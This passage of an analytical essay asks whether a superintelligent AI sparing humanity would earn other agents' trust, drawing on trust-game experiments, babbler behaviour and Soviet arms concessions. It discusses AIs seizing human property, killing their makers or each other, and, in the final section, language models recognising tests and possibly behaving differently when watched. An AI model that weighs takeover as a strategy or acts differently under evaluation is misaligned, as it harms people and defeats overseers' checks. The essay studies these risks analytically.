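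But the comparison with hens works best for an AI that never made an agreement with humans. A farmer can't break an agreement with a hen, because hens can't make agreements. An AI, however, might have signed contracts with humans or promised to protect them before it took power. If it then took everything they owned, it would be breaking its word, which is what a future partner is worried about.

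### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things. He argues that AIs would then have a reason to leave humans their property even after human labor becomes worthless. If AIs and humans relied on the same property system, he thinks, an AI that saw others take everything from humans would fear that it might be next.

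Assadi's example is Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that no one would feel their property was safe afterward, so people would work and invest less. He points to Russia after 1918, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops. On episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures were not the only cause.

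The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans do useful work, whereas humans in this future would do none, so AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that AIs that are useful now will later become obsolete. Suppose there are three grades of AI, and the weakest still works but expects newer models to replace it. Once replaced, it will live on its savings as humans do, so it has reason to oppose a rule that takes property from those who produce nothing.

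The weaker AI is trying to work out what rule the powerful follow and whether that rule protects it. Unlike in the reputation argument, it doesn't have to think that those who robbed humans are dishonest. Suppose it thinks three rules are equally likely: the powerful respect everyone's property, only that of AIs, or only that of anyone still useful. If it expects to stop being useful, it would keep its savings only under the first two, so it starts out 67 percent confident that they are safe. If the powerful then take everything humans own, that rules out the first rule, and the weaker AI's confidence drops to 50 percent. An AI that was sure to remain useful would be safe under all three rules, so it would learn nothing about its own safety.

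How the powerful treat humans is therefore most informative to observers who expect to be in a position like the humans' one day. This fits one of Assadi's historical cases, in which Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees in the 1830s and drove them off their land. Assadi says this made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened the wars that followed. Those tribes had good reason to think they were next, while European powers did not. Russia signed a commercial treaty with the United States in 1832, two years after Congress authorized the removals.

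The observers with the most to fear are also the weakest, and stronger AIs may have the least reason to want their trust, which limits how much protection humans would get. Assadi answered that weaker AIs could still matter as workers. If they did 40 percent of the work (Filan's figure), the strongest AIs might not want to frighten them into a strike. Filan replied that the strongest AIs could kill them and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might threaten to destroy the computers first.

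Filan also asked why humans kill pigs without worrying that AIs will follow their example. Assadi answered that animals don't respect a rule against killing either, so humans aren't breaking a mutual rule. But his own argument relies on the strong fearing someone stronger, regardless of what the weak do. His better answer was that most people have never considered that AIs might one day have power over them, while AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming. But Filan observed that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, though they have certainly considered this possibility.

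Assadi recognizes that his argument fails if a single AI becomes strong enough to do without everyone else, since it would have no one left to frighten. It also fails if AIs can coordinate so well that they no longer need property, or if they can all agree on a rule that protects only AIs. He thinks the danger is greatest when a powerful society of AIs meets humans suddenly, without a history of shared institutions. The closest historical case he finds is Tasmania, where British colonists killed or deported nearly all of the Aboriginal population. He puts the risk of human extinction or something similar at 5 to 10 percent even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

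Some observers may be AIs that destroyed their own makers. If they have kept their agreements with others since then, they know that an AI can kill its makers and still keep agreements, so they would have little reason to distrust another AI for killing humans. They might even be wary of an AI that had spared humans, in case it cared enough about weaker beings to want to punish those who kill them.

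## Experiments on how people judge cheap and costly kindness

Researchers have often tested how people judge one another, though no one can test how aliens or superintelligent AIs would. Many of these experiments use the trust game. One player, the sender, starts with some money and can pass any part of it to a second player, the receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes on, and the receiver decides how much to return. The amount sent measures the sender's trust, and the share returned measures the receiver's trustworthiness.

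People treat kindness toward others as a reason for trust. In an experiment from *Multiple Reputations*, senders knew only the receiver's reputation for competence and helpfulness. They sent receivers of medium competence an average of 24.8 pence if their reputation for helpfulness was low, 31.5 pence if it was medium and 35.6 pence if it was high.

### Helping without asking the price

A colleague who agrees at once to proofread your paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with the envelope game. Suppose Ann and Ben do business together. Each honest deal earns them 1 apiece, and there is a 90 percent chance that another deal will follow, so Ann can expect to earn 10 in total by staying honest. Before each deal, she receives an envelope with the amount she could make by cheating written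 inside. The amount is usually 2, but one time in ten it is 40. Ben loses 20 if she cheats, and he can see whether she opens the envelope.

If Ann looks and finds a 40, she will cheat, because 40 is more than she can expect from staying honest. Ben would lose an average of 1.1 per deal with a partner like that (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so he does better to leave anyone who looks. Ann can then earn 10 by never looking, or cheat once and make 5.8 on average. She keeps the envelopes closed. In general, cooperating without looking is stable when

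*a* / (1 − *s*) ≥ *pt* + (1 − *p*)*t*′,

where *a* is what Ann earns from an honest deal, *s* is the chance of another deal, *t* and *t*′ are the small and large temptations, and *p* is the chance that the temptation is small.

Looking does no harm if even the large temptation is worth less than the relationship. If the envelopes never offered more than 8, Ann would stay honest whatever she read, so Ben could let her look. He could also let her look if he lost only 5 when she cheated, since he would still come out ahead on average. So helping without checking how much one would give up is impressive only when the amount might be large, which is hardly true of an AI that could spare humans by giving up a little sunlight.

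The model also assumes that Ann can't look in secret. People often reveal that they are looking by hesitating, blushing or asking questions. Hoffman and his colleagues cite an experiment in which readers thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who hesitated first.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on whether people cooperate without calculating the cost in order to appear trustworthy. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers recorded how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they had decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating cooperators more than people who calculated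 and then cooperated, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

### A larger test

Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 experiments from one leading journal, with samples averaging 3.5 times the original size. Fourteen of the replications succeeded. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* among the failures. But the project tested only one result from each paper, so the failure doesn't cover everything Jordan and her colleagues reported.

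Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran a much larger test, with 13,073 people in Britain across five experiments. In the first, each participant was told that someone had sent 10 pence in a trust game, which became 30 pence, and that the receiver had kept it all. Neither player was real. The participant had 10 pence and could pay to give the victim 15 pence. The participant knew only that the price would be between nothing and 10 pence, but could check it before deciding whether to help. The price was always 5 pence. The participant then became the receiver in a trust game with an observer, who had 10 pence to send.

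When observers would never know whether participants had checked the price, 78 percent of participants checked it, compared with 69 percent when observers would know.

The welfare tradeoff ratio *w* suggests how observers should interpret this. Suppose a participant cares only about the money that they and the victim end up with. If their *w* is 0.5, they will help at any price up to 7.5 pence, so they have a reason to check. Someone whose *w* is above 0.67 will help even at 10 pence, and someone whose *w* is zero or less wouldn't help even if it were free, so neither has a reason to check. The table compares these thresholds with what happened. The last column shows what an observer would get back, on average, for sending all 10 pence.

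| What the participant did | *w* that this suggests | Share that observers sent | Share that participants returned | Return on 10 pence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped without checking | Above 0.67 | 63% | 49% | 14.6 pence |
| Checked, then helped | Above 0.33 | 61% | 44% | 13.1 pence |
| Checked, then didn't help | Below 0.33 | 30% | 21% | 6.4 pence |
| Neither checked nor helped | Zero or less | 29% | 16% | 4.7 pence |

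The shares participants returned follow the order the thresholds predict. Helpers who hadn't checked returned five percentage points more than helpers who had, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the two kinds of non-helper could be due to chance.

Observers, though, paid little attention to checking. They sent helpers who hadn't checked only about three points more than helpers who had, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among people who had understood the rules well, the difference grew to between five and six points and just reached statistical significance. But *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought*, the researchers' own account of the project, counts 41 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold about two would appear to be confirmed by chance even if all were false. Observers cared far more about whether the participant had helped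 at all, and sent helpers twice as much as non-helpers.

The results also fit the earlier point that destroying humans would be stronger evidence than sparing them. About 84 percent of participants helped, and they returned roughly 45 percent of what they received. Those who refused to help returned about 20 percent. An observer who doesn't know whether someone helped should therefore expect that person to return about 41 percent. Learning that the person helped raises this estimate by four points, and learning that they refused lowers it by 21.

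The more surprising result is that helping predicted trustworthiness at all. Helping cost only 5 pence, and helpers received about 10 pence more than non-helpers after the observer's transfer was tripled. A selfish participant who foresaw this would have helped the victim and then kept everything the observer sent. But helpers returned more than twice the share that non-helpers did. Some selfish people evidently didn't think that far ahead, or didn't care to act on it. A superintelligence would be much less likely to miss a chance to profit by imitating helpers.

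### Paying to punish

If observers looked only at what people give up, two acts that required the same sacrifice would earn the same trust, whatever they achieved. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) describes a model that works this way. In it, patient people are more willing to make a sacrifice now and to return a favor later, so others can judge their reliability from the size of the sacrifice. How much good they do makes no difference, so the same logic would apply to a display of loyalty that benefits nobody.

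Real observers seem to care what the money is used for. In Engeler and Raihani's second experiment, participants could pay to take 15 pence from the cheat instead of giving 15 pence to the victim. The price was the same, but only 39 percent paid it. Observers sent punishers about half their money, no more than they sent people who hadn't punished and much less than they sent helpers. Punishing without checking the price earned no extra trust. But punishers returned about as large a share as helpers had, so observers underestimated how trustworthy they were.

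Earlier experiments had found that people trusted those who punished a cheat more than those who did nothing, and that the punishers were in fact more trustworthy. But punishment was a weaker signal when the punisher could have helped the victim directly, likely because someone may punish out of spite or competitiveness. Seubert and Böckler (2025), in *Evaluation of third-party punishment depends on its type and severity*, add that people also judge punishers by how, and how harshly, they punish. A punisher's willingness to pay shows that they wanted something, but observers still have to work out what it was.

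### Apologies and discarded money

Apologies raise a similar question about motives, because anyone who wants to be forgiven can say sorry. Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe reported in 2009 that people find an apology more sincere when the offender gives something up to make it. *Cooperating to show that you care* applies to intentions the usual condition for an honest signal, that it is worth sending only if it is true. This would explain why the sacrifice matters. A long trip to apologize in person is worthwhile if you want to keep a friend, but not if you are about to drop them.

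Ohtsubo's *Costly reputation maintenance behavior is a building block of human cooperation* describes a later experiment in which players could give a resource to a partner or keep it. Refusing a partner who had been uncooperative was justified, but it could look like greed. The researchers therefore let players throw away the resource they had just refused to give, which helped no one, and didn't tell them what purpose this might serve. Players threw the resource away more often after a justified refusal than after an unjustified one. Others then tended to give to those who had thrown it away, and not to those who had kept it.

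This waste was evidence of a motive, unlike burning banknotes in public, because it removed the gain that had made the refusal suspicious. A player who had refused out of greed would have had to give up what they were greedy for. But a patient cheat could still throw away one resource to get a larger one in the next round.

### Small courtesies and profitable charity

Some kind acts require almost no sacrifice. Niels Van Doesum and a large international team (2021) studied one such act with 8,354 people in 31 countries and regions. Each participant chose one item from a small set, such as three identical pens and one of a different color, knowing that someone else would choose next. Taking the odd one left the next person with no real choice. Participants could easily avoid this by taking one of the identical items, but many took the odd one, and the share who left it varied considerably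 between countries.

So even a courtesy that requires almost no sacrifice can reveal differences between people, at least when they don't treat it as a test. If applicants knew that their choice of pen decided who got a well-paid job, nearly everyone would leave the odd one for someone else.

People also seem to think less of someone they suspect of such a motive. George Newman and Daylian Cain reported in 2014 that people can think worse of a good deed that also serves the doer than of a selfish act that does no good. In one of their experiments, participants read about a man who volunteered where a woman worked in order to win her affection. They judged him more harshly if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, although his motive was the same and the shelter needed the help more.

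Newman and Cain think that when someone does good for selfish reasons, people imagine how much better it would be to do it selflessly, but that they don't make this comparison when someone is merely selfish. Participants judged the giver less harshly when reminded that the giver could have done no good at all. Researchers later repeated two of the experiments in a preregistered study, with methods fixed in advance. *Tainted altruism* reports that 501 people, chosen to be fairly representative of the United States, responded much as the original participants had.

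This result is a problem for an AI that hopes to be admired for sparing humans, but it doesn't mean that observers would prefer an AI that killed humans. Newman and Cain compared self-interested charity with harmless selfishness, such as working in a coffee shop to meet someone. They also asked mainly for moral judgments, which may differ from predictions. An observer who cared only about predicting behavior might give no credit to a man who volunteers at a shelter for a selfish reason, but would have no reason to rate him below a man who serves coffee for the same reason, since volunteering is no added evidence of bad character.

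Experiments on cooperation suggest that people value kindness more when the person doing it expects no reward. In one experiment cited by Hoffman and his colleagues, people cooperated more with someone who had helped a third party while believing that nobody would have a chance to repay the help.

People don't always distrust those who profit from a useful act. In the experiments in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), one player decided how much money to share with another, and a third could punish the first by taking money away. Some punishers earned a bonus each time they punished. Players preferred to play with a paid punisher, even though paid punishers undermined cooperation and left the players poorer. When the researchers explained the game to 286 new people, 63 percent expected the recipient to get more money if the punisher was paid. People may overlook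 a selfish motive when they expect to benefit from it, and that expectation can be wrong.

### What keeps people honest

Most of these experiments didn't vary how much a dishonest person would lose by imitating an honest one. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) varied this separately from the cost to honest people. In the study, 196 students in Budapest played a game for money. Some were signalers, either blue or yellow, and only they knew their color. Each signaler sent one of two meaningless symbols to a receiver, who decided whether to award a prize of 1,200 forints. Every signaler wanted the prize, but receivers did best by giving it to blue signalers and refusing yellow ones.

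The researchers set up three kinds of costs:

- Both symbols cost a signaler the same, so nothing tied either symbol to a color.
- One symbol cost every signaler 1,500 forints more than the other. This was more than the prize, so no one could gain by using it.
- The more expensive symbol cost yellow signalers 1,500 forints extra but blue ones only 200 extra. Blue signalers could gain by using it, and yellow ones could not.

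They combined each of these with three costs for a blue signaler who sent the symbol meant to identify blue. The signaler either paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100 forints. If honest signals must be costly, only the 100-forint payment should have kept people honest.

Whether blue signalers paid for the symbol made no clear difference to honesty. Signals were honest 60 percent of the time when they paid, 57 percent when the symbol was free and 59 percent when they received money for it. The cost of cheating mattered much more. Signals were honest 71 percent of the time when the symbol was more expensive for yellow signalers, compared with 56 percent when the extra cost was the same for everyone and 49 percent when there was no extra cost. Receivers judged the signaler's color correctly 58 percent of the time in the first case, and no more often than chance in the other two.

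The experiment only weakly tested whether paying more makes signals more honest, because 100 forints is a twelfth of the prize. But blue signalers who received money were about as honest as those who paid, which is hard to reconcile with the handicap principle. Even under the best conditions, signalers were far from fully honest. In the last rounds, more than 90 percent of yellow signalers avoided the expensive symbol, but only about 65 percent of blue signalers used it. The students may have needed more practice, since each game lasted only 20 rounds.

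The students also tried to be honest when honesty didn't benefit them. When both symbols cost the same, some groups began to associate one symbol with blue, and other groups began to associate the other symbol with it. Overall, receivers still did no better than chance. The students switched roles from round to round, which may have made them more honest than people who always played the same role. For an AI with a Dyson swarm, sparing humanity is most like the version of the game where both symbols cost the same.

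### Human observers and small sums

These experiments show how people infer character from an act, and in some cases whether they are right. The inference is correct when the trait they see and the trait they infer go together in the people being judged. Engeler and Raihani's observers were right to trust helpers because British adults who are more willing to help a cheated stranger also tend to be more willing to return money. These traits may not go together in AIs, because training might produce one without the other. An alien could find out by meeting many AIs, but not from experiments on humans alone.

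People can use hesitation as evidence because human deliberation takes time and is hard to hide. An AI could need only a fraction of a second to work out what it would lose by sparing humans, or it could have known long before the question arose. But a non-human observer that could read the AI's records might see exactly what it had calculated, which no participant in a trust game can do.

The sums in these experiments are a poor match for the AI case. Five pence was half of what Engeler and Raihani gave their participants, but for someone with £50,000 in savings it is one millionth of their wealth, the share that Turchin asks of an AI. Measured against savings like that, the participants' kindness was already cheap, and observers still learned from it. But the participants also had little to gain from being trusted. Helping brought in about twice what it cost, whereas in the model of an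 AI that spares humanity, trust was worth 2.2 million times what the AI gave up.

No experiment has come close to matching the AI's situation. Researchers would need someone with about £22 million, who would show kindness by giving a stranger one penny and would receive £22,000 for being trusted.

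## Observed cases: birds that feed subordinates and Soviet concessions

Outside the laboratory, much more than a few pence is often at stake. Biologists have argued for decades about whether a small desert bird helps its companions to impress them. Historians can trace how Western leaders reacted when the Soviet Union began giving up weapons and foreign influence in the 1980s.

### A bird that insists on helping

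The Arabian babbler is a songbird about the size of a thrush that lives in groups of 2 to 20. From 1971 Zahavi studied a population in the desert of southern Israel, where the birds became so used to people that he could watch them from a meter or two away. Each group has a strict ranking, and usually only the top male and female breed. The others help feed the chicks. Group members also take turns as sentinel, perching high in a tree to watch for danger while the rest search for food.

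Zahavi thought that babblers gain prestige by helping, because a bird that gives away food or feeding time proves that it can spare them. He was applying his handicap principle to generosity. Penn and Számadó reject that principle as a general theory. In 1986 he and T. R. Carlisle reported that among young babblers, higher-ranking birds often brought food to lower-ranking ones. The lower-ranking birds sometimes tried to avoid taking it, and the higher-ranking birds then hit or chased them. When a subordinate offered food to a dominant bird, the dominant always refused and attacked it. Some birds snatched food from a subordinate on its way to feed a fledgling, then fed the fledgling themselves.

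A bird that only wanted the fledgling to eat would have no reason to do this, since the food was already on its way. Helpers also turned back from the nest with food still in their beaks, usually when a more dominant bird was nearby. Carlisle and Zahavi concluded that the birds were competing for the credit.

Jonathan Wright tested this idea by watching babblers feed 27 broods over three breeding seasons. In a 1997 paper, he reported that group members brought food at similar rates whatever their sex or rank. They all brought more as the chicks grew and less when the group was larger. He found no sign that dominant birds interfered with subordinates at the nest. Broods that got more food were heavier when they left the nest, and many helpers were close relatives of the chicks. Wright argued that babblers feed chicks because it helps the chicks, which carry many of the same genes.

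An experiment by Wright and Dingemanse (1999), reported in *Parents and helpers compensate for experimental changes in the provisioning effort*, supported him. They gave extra food to one or two subordinates in each group. Those birds visited the nest more often, but the others visited less, and the group's total number of visits did not rise significantly. If the birds had been competing for prestige, the others should have tried to keep up. Their drop in visits is what you would expect if they were responding to how hungry the chicks were.

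### The fight over guard duty

The Zahavis' reply concerned guarding rather than feeding chicks. *Competition over guarding in the Arabian babbler* (Dattner, Zahavi and Zahavi, 2016) analyzed 637 hours of morning observations, mostly of groups with two adult males and one adult female. The top male, or alpha, guarded more than any other bird on 80 percent of the days. He also kept interrupting the second-ranking male, or beta. About a third of all replacements came within a minute of the previous sentinel starting, so the birds were probably not relieving a tired sentinel. And since the groups had a sentinel for only about 23 minutes in each hour, an alpha who wanted his group to be safer could have guarded when no other bird was guarding.

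Wright had argued that heavier, better-fed birds guard more because they can spare the time from feeding. Dattner and colleagues found no such link among birds of the same rank. Several betas weighed slightly more than their alphas and still guarded much less. When four betas drove out their alphas, their guarding rose from an average of 1.7 bouts an hour to 3.9. Betas also guarded more when the alpha was sitting on eggs, which suggests that he had been keeping them from guarding more.

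This is good evidence that the males compete to guard, but they may not be competing for prestige. Stephen Rothstein, who reviewed the paper, suggested that the alpha guards to spot intruding males who might mate with his partner. That would explain why he guards most during courtship. Zahavi answered that breeding females don't mate with males from neighboring groups, so the alpha's rival is the beta. He added that intruders threaten subordinates too, because they drive out every resident of their own sex. Rothstein also saw little evidence that prestige exists or that it helps a bird to breed. No one has measured what a babbler loses or gains by guarding.

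In the white-browed sparrow weaver, an African bird, dominant males also guard more than others. But Walker, York and Young (2016), in *Sexually selected sentinels*, never saw a bird attack a sentinel and had no reason to suspect that any bird interfered with another's guarding. Dominant males can evidently have reasons to guard more without fighting over who guards.

### Guarding with no one to impress

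A good way to test whether an animal helps for show is to watch it when it has no audience. Babblers sometimes leave their group or are driven out, and then live alone, hiding in the territory of a group that would chase them away. Ostreiher and Heifetz (2017), in *The sentinel behaviour of Arabian babbler floaters*, followed 38 of these loners over 22 years and compared how each one behaved alone with how it had behaved in its group.

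All 38 birds still stood guard when alone, for an average of 8.4 minutes an hour, compared with 11.3 when they had companions. They gave alarm calls at about the same rate, although there was no one left to warn. The calls may signal to a predator that the bird has seen it and that an attack is likely to fail. Most guarding therefore seems to serve the sentinel itself, and the benefit to the group may be a by-product.

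Birds that had once been dominant cut their guarding much more, from 15.9 minutes an hour to 8.6, while former subordinates went from 9.5 to 8.4. Prestige might account for the seven-minute drop, but Ostreiher and Heifetz point out that a dominant bird also has more to fear from intruders and loses its privileged access to food when it leaves the group. A loner on a treetop also risks being seen by the owners of the territory, so it may guard less than it would if it were merely unobserved.

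Outside the Arabian babbler, researchers have found little evidence that birds that help mainly for other reasons do even a little extra when it gets them noticed. *Is provisioning rate of parents and helpers influenced by the simulated presence of novel individuals?* reports that experiments on birds have repeatedly failed to show that helping at the nest works as a signal. In *Feeding nestlings does not function as a signal of social prestige*, Nomano, Browning and colleagues studied chestnut-crowned babblers, an Australian species not closely related to the Arabian babbler. Helpers unrelated to the breeding female, and so with the most to gain by impressing her, worked no harder than her relatives.

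### Strength or goodwill

Even if the Zahavis are right, a babbler's generosity is mainly evidence of strength. In their account, a male who guards and interrupts his rivals demonstrates "its general ability and its control over its competitors". Alphas who took over guard duty gave food to the beta far more often than to young birds, who surely needed it more. On rare occasions the alpha pushed the food into an unwilling bird's beak. Some subordinates refused a gift and then immediately took bread from the observer, so they were hungry but didn't want food from a superior.

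Carlisle and Zahavi thought that helping could lead to cooperation. A babbler that gains status by helping rather than by attacking rivals keeps the partners it needs to defend the territory. A partner might reasonably prefer such a bird. But even after the two have lived together and shared guard duty for years, the alpha who feeds the beta is also trying to stop him from breeding, and the beta may eventually drive the alpha out.

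If a superintelligence kept humans alive the way an alpha babbler feeds his rival, this would show observers that it was strong enough to do so, which they would already know from its Dyson swarm.

### A concession that an aggressor would not fake

States have the opposite problem, since a strong state may frighten others even if it has no plans to attack. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, each side arms because it fears the other, and its weapons make the other more afraid. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the debate, offensive realists think states must assume the worst about one another, while others think peaceful states can always find a concession that is costly enough to be believed but not too costly to risk.

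According to Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), peaceful states can reassure each other with such a concession if they are more willing than aggressors to take risks for mutual cooperation. A simplified game with invented payoffs shows why.

| Outcome for a state | If it is peaceful | If it is an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides disarm | 10 | 6 |
| It stays armed and the other disarms | 6 | 10 |
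| Both stay armed | 0 | 0 |
| It disarms and the other stays armed | −10 | −10 |

A peaceful state prefers mutual disarmament to taking advantage of its rival, and an aggressor prefers the reverse. Each side thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is peaceful. If they had to disarm all at once, a peaceful state would stay armed, because its average payoff would be 0 from disarming and 3 from staying armed. Suppose instead that they disarm in two steps, and a peaceful state takes the second step only if its rival took the first.

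If the first step covers half of all weapons, a peaceful state that takes it gains 10 from a peaceful rival and loses 5 to an aggressor, for an average of 2.5. If it stays armed, it averages only 1.5. An aggressor could also take the first step to exploit its rival at the second. It would gain 8 from a peaceful rival (3 at the first step and 5 at the second) and lose 5 to another aggressor, for an average of 1.5. If it stays armed from the start, it averages 2.5. So only peaceful states take the first step, and each side learns whether the other is peaceful.

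A first step covering one tenth of the weapons would not work, because an aggressor would get an average payoff of 4.3 by faking it and 0.5 by staying armed. A first step of four fifths would be too dangerous for a peaceful state. With these payoffs, the first step has to cover between 42 and 62 percent of the weapons.

States that trust each other less can start smaller. If each gives the other only a 10 percent chance of being peaceful, a first step of about one tenth is enough, because an aggressor now expects to meet another aggressor and has little to gain by faking. But no first step works if aggressors can take the risk too easily. At even odds, if an aggressor is so secure that it loses only 1, instead of 10, by disarming alone, it will fake any first step smaller than 67 percent, and a peaceful state won't take one larger than 62 percent.

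Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, also find that the cost of a signal must fall within an intermediate range. In their model, each generation has only an unreliable memory of the last encounter with the other side. Peaceful groups sometimes send a costly reassurance, but only after an alarming encounter. These messages can prevent unnecessary wars but can also prolong a stalemate once fighting has begun.

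### Which Soviet concessions changed minds

In August 1985, five months after becoming leader of the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing. The suspension lasted a year and a half, while the United States went on testing. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests. A country in that position could pause for a while without losing much, whether or not it wanted peace.

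The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987, required much more of the Soviet Union. It agreed to destroy more than 1,800 missiles, about twice as many as the United States, and to let American inspectors onto its bases. But it kept longer-range missiles that could hit the same European cities. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had warned that such a deal could leave Western Europe more exposed to the Soviet army, so people disagreed about whether the treaty was a Soviet concession or a good bargain for Moscow.

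In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, where they had been fighting since 1979. They began to withdraw on May 15. Two weeks later, a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire. Reagan said no, he had been talking about another time. It is hard to tell how much the treaty and the withdrawal each contributed to his change of mind, because they came so close together and he had also met Gorbachev four times by then.

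Margaret Thatcher made up her mind earlier than he did. She said in December 1984, before Gorbachev took power, that she could do business with him. In November 1988 she said that the Cold War was over, and the largest military concession came after that.

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, or about a tenth, within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. The same day, Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told a Senate committee that if his staff had predicted such a cut a week earlier, people would have said they were crazy. His remark suggests that the announcement had a high likelihood ratio, because analysts had thought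 an ordinary Soviet leader was very unlikely to make such a cut.

Yet the Soviet concessions did not convince the next American government. George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and ordered a long review of policy toward Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that month that the Cold War was not over, and suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western allies. He worried that a friendlier Soviet Union might persuade the West to be less vigilant, then resume the rivalry from a stronger position.

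Bush and his advisers became more confident later in 1989, when Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. Scowcroft wrote afterward that for him the Cold War ended when the Soviets accepted a united Germany in NATO in 1990. Kydd argues that Gorbachev won trust only through costly signals such as the withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union had given up most of what had made it threatening by the time the most doubtful observers were satisfied.

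In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) examines nine cases in which the Soviet Union tried to reassure the United States. He proposes that American officials believed a signal when the leaders who sent it would suffer politically if it failed, and that this risk mattered more than the cost to the country. On this view, Gorbachev would be more credible because many of his own generals disliked the troop cuts. A leader who could make the army or the public bear all the consequences would be less convincing.

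### Different readings of the same concession

Scowcroft had some reason for his doubts. The Soviet economy was in trouble and the army was a heavy burden on it, so even a leader who planned to resume the contest later might have cut troops, partly to save money. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust, and that shifts in power and interests do not fully explain it. But an American official in 1989 had to decide between these explanations while events were still under way.

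Suppose one official gives Gorbachev a 50 percent chance of being sincere and another gives him 10 percent. If both think a sincere leader is four times as likely as an insincere one to carry out the cut, seeing it raises the first official's confidence to 80 percent and the second's to 31 percent. But if the second official instead believes that a failing economy would give an insincere leader an 80 percent chance of making the same cut, compared with 90 percent for a sincere one, that official's confidence rises only to 11 percent. The same concession then leaves the two further apart, because they disagree about how much an insincere leader would sacrifice by making it.

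People often seem to read the same costly signal differently. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, challenge the usual assumption that a costly signal means the same thing to everyone who sees it. They expected people to accept signals that fit their general beliefs and dismiss those that don't. In survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed the least reassurance, so costly signals divided opinion. Members of the public have less information than a president's advisers and less reason to get the answer right, but Scowcroft and Thatcher also disagreed about Gorbachev for years.

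An alien observer might have no such prejudices about AIs, or it might have much stronger ones. If an AI that kept its makers alive had deceived the observer before, the observer could treat living humans as a sign of danger.

### Rivals and dependents

Both an alpha babbler and the Soviet Union could suffer real harm by giving something up. The babbler may weigh less than the bird he is trying to impress, and the Soviet Union faced an alliance at least as strong as itself. The 500,000 troops were a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, whereas Turchin's millionth would have been five soldiers. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth would have been equivalent to giving a single soldier less than one day off a year, which would not have changed anyone's mind in Washington about Gorbachev.

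The Soviet concessions also reassured the West by making an attack harder. With fewer tanks and no river-crossing units near the border, the Soviet army would have struggled more to launch a surprise attack even if Gorbachev was lying about his intentions, and Western generals could count the forces that remained. Sparing humans doesn't make an AI any less able to attack anyone else, so an observer can rely only on what the act suggests about its character.

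Most of these concessions were also made to a rival that could strike back. Leaving Afghanistan benefited a much weaker country, but the war was killing thousands of Soviet soldiers and costing a great deal of money, so an aggressor might have left as well. The release of political prisoners is a closer comparison to a superintelligence's kindness to humans. Reagan argued in October 1986 that a government that breaks faith with its own people cannot be trusted to keep faith with foreign powers. Turchin wants observers to draw much the same inference about AIs. Two months after Reagan's remark, Gorbachev allowed the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to return to Moscow from internal exile.

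Bringing Sakharov home cost almost no money, but it was risky because of what he might do next. He went on to criticize the government in public and win a seat in the new Soviet legislature. An AI would run no such risk if it merely kept alive humans who had no power to oppose it.

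## Evidence from present AI systems and from how companies treat them

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, behave well toward people and other AIs in many tests. Unlike with babblers or Soviet leaders, researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, vary the cues that it is being watched, and sometimes read the reasoning it produces before it acts.

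### Good conduct in a test

AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models, with 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A human comparison group scored 0.92. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using only a model's internal activity. It scored above 0.7 on the same scale for all six models studied.

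*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a model may recognize a test without saying so, and may say so without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 models, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which of these abilities the tests measured.

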